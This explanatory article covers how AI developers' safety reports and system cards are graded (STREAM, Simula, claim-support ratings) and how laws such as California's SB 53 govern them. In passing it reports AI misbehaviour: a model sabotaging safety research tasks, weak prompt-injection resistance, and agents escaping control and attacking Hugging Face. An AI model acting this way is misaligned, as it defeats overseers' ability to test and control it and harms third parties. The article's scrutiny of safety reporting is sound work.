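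Some of the interpretation criteria concern the developer's decision more than the test. The developer should forecast how much the model will improve over the next three to six months with better prompts and tools, state how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements among them. A reader who learns that staff had two days, or that three of eight staff members wanted a higher risk rating, has good reason to look more closely.

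STREAM grades only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an excellent description of a useless test. Readers could then at least see from the description that the test was useless.

### How three reports scored

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers graded independently. All three then met to settle disagreements, and voted on the few they couldn't resolve. Before finalizing the grades, they sent them to the companies and considered any objections.

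Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human markers and those for automated ones. Counting each pair of alternatives once leaves 23 criteria. For eight of these, at least one report met the criterion fully. For another eight, at least one report met the criterion partly, but none met it fully. No report met any of the other seven, even partly.

The figure of 16 out of 23 makes each report look better than it was, because it combines the best passages from all three. The Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria on its best test, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The companies could therefore improve by copying one another. On the virology test, for instance, Google DeepMind left out human scores and the others left out confidence intervals.

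The seven criteria that nobody met include example questions, full details of elicitation, and falsification conditions. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have left out example questions for fear of helping attackers or contaminating future training data. But a developer can black out the name of a pathogen, and publishing one question contaminates training data far less than publishing the whole test.

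Falsification conditions are harder to write because companies weigh many pieces of evidence together. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test but hadn't explained how a different combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues recommend that developers publish an example set of results that would indicate a higher risk than expected. Developers could still revise their interpretation later, as long as they did so openly.

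The graded reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so none of the companies was trying to meet it. Typical reports of the time were probably worse. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so their study can't show whether people who hadn't would give the same grades.

Government bodies have since drafted guidance that applies to more kinds of test. NIST, the US standards agency, took comments until March 2026 on its draft practices for automated benchmark tests. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators first state what a test is for and which uses of the model it should inform. Someone reading a report on cyberattacks can use this guidance alongside STREAM, since most of STREAM's questions also make sense outside biology.

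### Reassuring headlines and unsupported claims

A checklist can establish that a report contains a fact, but not whether readers are likely to notice it. To judge that, someone has to read the whole document and compare its summary with its details. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, does this. It compares the card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

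The card included tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Simula objected that Anthropic had reported these setbacks quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic would not lose marks for this on a checklist that covers only whether the results are included.

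"Seven times more likely" is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold, but the second would make the model useless for safety research. Anyone who repeats the finding should give the starting and final rates.

The Simula researchers also found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depended on Anthropic's internal tools, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public. The scores may still be correct, but readers have to take them on trust. A background safeguard also lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users, so an outsider who tests the public model could get a low score and not realize that the safeguard caused it.

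Simula found similar problems across the industry, including comparable safety setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It judged that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about rival models and contamination, even though Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination. Someone who read only the criticism of Anthropic might wrongly conclude that its rivals were more open. The researchers analyzed documents and didn't test any models, so their findings don't show which model is safest.

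A third way to judge reports is to rate claims one by one. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. Only 38.1% of the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

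An unsubstantiated claim can still be true, so these figures don't mean that a fifth of the claims were false. The figures also come from a mix of documents that may differ greatly from the largest developers' system cards. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the well-supported share. That interval should probably be wider, because the 412 claims came from only 92 documents and so aren't independent.

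Even so, the weak result for safety claims is worrying. Readers can rarely check these claims themselves, as they often can with a model's speed or its score on a public test, so they need the developer to supply the evidence.

### Grading a half-page report

Suppose the developer in the running example publishes this account of its main model:

> We tested whether Model A could help a novice make a biological weapon. The test has 100 questions, written by experts. Each describes a failed biology experiment and asks for the most likely cause. We used standard prompts on a near-final version of the model without safeguards. Model A scored 60%, while a panel of expert biologists averaged 62%. We also considered other internal evidence. We conclude that Model A is below expert level and gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. We will therefore release it without biological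 filters.

This sounds careful, and it contains more detail than many announcements. The table grades it on twelve of STREAM's criteria.

| Criterion | What the developer wrote | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Named the novice, the weapon and the skill, but not why the skill matters | 0.5 |
| Meaning of the score | Gave no score that would show the ability to be present or absent | 0 |
| Example question | None | 0 |
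| Number of questions | 100 | 1 |
| Model version | Near-final and without safeguards, but no estimate of how it differs from the released one | 0.5 |
| Elicitation | "Standard prompts", with nothing about tools or attempts | 0 |
| Uncertainty | None | 0 |
| Other test conditions | No results, and no statement that there were none | 0 |
| People in the comparison | "Expert biologists", with no number or qualifications | 0 |
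| Human scores | An average without a margin of error | 0.5 |
| Conclusion | Linked to a decision, but with unexplained "other internal evidence" | 0.5 |
| Falsification | None | 0 |

The total is 3 out of 12. The zeros for uncertainty and other test conditions are the most serious. The two-point gap between the model and the biologists could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that the model is below expert level. The developer also left out the most important result, the model's 80% score with a search tool and several attempts.

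Here is a version that would get full marks:

> We are concerned that a novice with a biology degree could use Model A to make a known pathogen. Our consultants told us that such people often give up when experiments fail, so we tested whether the model could explain failures. The test doesn't measure hands-on guidance, which is harder to give. We tested the version we plan to release, with its safeguards off, on all 100 questions. This one is easier than most: "A student's yeast failed to grow in any flask, although the same recipe worked last week. This time she added the yeast while the broth was still very hot. What is the most likely cause?" The model correctly answered that the heat had killed the yeast. With one attempt per question and no search tool, Model A scored 60% (95% confidence interval 50 to 70). Twelve biologists with PhDs, recruited from two universities, averaged 62% (56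 to 68) under the same conditions. With a search tool and ten attempts, counting a question as correct if any answer was right, the model scored 80% (72 to 88). We ran the test once in each condition. The appendix gives our prompts, time limits and other settings. On 1 March, before we began, we sent a government AI institute our rule for interpreting the results. If the model scored below 70% in both conditions, we would conclude that it couldn't give a novice meaningful help, because the questions are much easier than the real work. If it scored 70% or more in either, we couldn't rule this out. It scored 80% in the second condition, so we will release it with biological filters. This test was our main evidence. In a private test of weapons knowledge, the model answered 23 of 33 questions correctly, which also gave us no reason to rule out the danger.

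The rewrite is about four times as long, but nearly all of it is facts the developer already had. The most important change is to the decision, because the developer can't publish the 80% figure beside its own rule and still release the model without filters.

STREAM would not have forced the developer to run the second test. A developer that had never tried a search tool could get full credit on that criterion by saying so and explaining why. Readers could then decide that the test was too weak. But a developer that had obtained the 80% result and falsely denied it would get the same mark, because graders see only the report. To detect the false denial, readers have to rely on outside evaluators, whistleblowers or the law.

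### What developers must disclose by law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Under the state's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, any developer of a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions.

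Developers that make less than $500 million have fewer duties, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which they can do in a system card. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they manage such risks.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public doesn't automatically get these summaries.

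*California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A company doesn't have to report on a model's ability to commit ordinary fraud, for example.

None of these provisions requires a confidence interval, the number of attempts or an example question. The half-page report that scored 3 out of 12 would come close to satisfying the section's requirements for risk assessments. The developer would mainly have to add whether outside evaluators took part and what else it had done under its framework. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to follow industry best practices in their disclosures, and checklists like STREAM are useful because they spell out what those practices are.

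New York's RAISE Act is similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it was still untested in December 2026. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

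The European Union puts more emphasis on reporting to a regulator. Developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks have legal duties under the EU's AI Act, and can show compliance by signing a code of practice from July 2025. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. The code also requires a report on each of these models, including its evaluations and the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The detailed report goes to the AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

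The code also has requirements for external evaluation, but evaluators with too little access can't learn much. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes levels of access that correspond to those requirements. The levels cover what evaluators can do with the model, what information they get about it and how much time they have. A developer could use them to tell readers what its evaluators were able to check.

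### When a misleading claim breaks the law

SB 53 forbids developers from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also forbids large developers from misleading people about whether they are following their own frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

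In the running example, the developer wrote that Model A gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons, despite a score of 80% that was evidence against this claim. If the developer knew about the 80% and left it out, it would find it hard to claim good faith. If it sincerely thought that only the 60% mattered, a court would still have to decide whether that was reasonable. If it had never run the second test, its statement might be wrong but lawful. The exception protects honest mistakes, but it could also make a company less eager to look for unfavorable results.

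The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. When legislators amended the bill, they cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. Fines may matter less to a company than the publicity, or the records that come out during a lawsuit.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, California's AI safety law. Fortune (2026) reported the first accusation in February. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which the company didn't appear to have put in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In September, the group said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments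 it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026).

These are accusations, not court findings. The first shows a weakness in laws that hold companies to their own frameworks. If a framework is vague, it is hard to prove that the company broke it or lied about following it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. In their assessment of twelve frameworks, Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best commitment from any of the twelve on each point would have scored 54%, so companies could make their frameworks much more specific using commitments that already exist.

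SB 53 also did not cover the most serious incident of its first year, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considered the gap a mistake. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that result in harm, which may help explain the gap. After the attack, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

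### Consumer and securities law

California used older laws instead. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on those two subjects and doesn't mention SB 53.

The case is partly about misleading safety claims. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For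 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). If a court accepts Bonta's argument, developers will be liable in California for false assurances about how they test models, even when SB 53 doesn't apply.

Other states are taking a similar approach. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, alleging that the company had used deceptive practices to launch ChatGPT and disregarded safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

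Consumer law also covers exaggerated claims about what a product can do, which SB 53 mostly does not address. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer". The commission alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. A developer that announces its AI "rivals expert biologists" without a human baseline is in a similar position.

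Securities law applies when a claim could influence investors. In the United States, a company mustn't misstate an important fact in connection with the sale of its shares, or leave out one that readers need in order not to be misled. In March 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission penalized two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about their use of AI. The rules are especially strict for the document a company files before it first sells shares to the public. A buyer who sues over an important misstatement in that document generally doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so its statements about what its models can do matter to shareholders as well as to safety researchers.

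The EU's rules are stricter in that they also penalize incomplete information. Under the AI Act as adopted, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include answering a Commission request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These powers apply from August 2026. A developer that answered a request with the 60% figure and left out the 80% figure could be fined even if everything it wrote was true.

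### The paperwork objection

Some researchers worry that developers will treat checklists and legal duties as box-ticking, a problem that Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) call "compliance washing" in *EvalCards*. A developer can meet a legal requirement by disclosing information that is incomplete, one-sided or based on a weak test. Longer documents can make this worse, because few customers or officials will read a whole system card to find one bad result.

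Dhar and colleagues propose a short card that is "easy to write", "easy to understand" and "hard to miss". It lists each test, the ability it measures, how the developer scored it, and the result with a simple prompt. The card would appear wherever people get the model. It would help buyers, but the developer would still choose which tests to include, and a safety argument won't fit on one page. The card therefore works better as the first page of a full report than as a replacement for one.

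Legal liability can also lead companies to say less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that a company worried about making a misleading statement may avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The concern is reasonable for interviews and blog posts, where silence is lawful, but weaker for a new model's transparency report, where a large developer must summarize its risk assessments. The good-faith exception should reassure a company that wants to speak honestly about uncertain evidence, though its lawyers may still advise against it.

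Companies may also weaken their frameworks to make them harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that had made commitments less specific without a clear justification. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring a large developer to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, though the developer can still weaken its commitments.

The best reply to the paperwork objection is that outsiders have used the paperwork. Anthropic's system card included the sevenfold increase, and without that figure Simula's researchers could not have criticized the company for playing it down. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's conduct with a framework that OpenAI had published. California's case relies partly on OpenAI's public assurances about monitoring and secure testing. Critics can check a specific claim once a company publishes it, even if hardly anyone reads it when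 it appears.

That reply doesn't address facts that never appear in a public document. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced in September that the state had subpoenaed OpenAI for information. By November, Bonta alleged that the company had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If even a state with subpoena power struggles to get a developer's records, a law that requires only summaries will depend heavily on the honesty of the people who write them.
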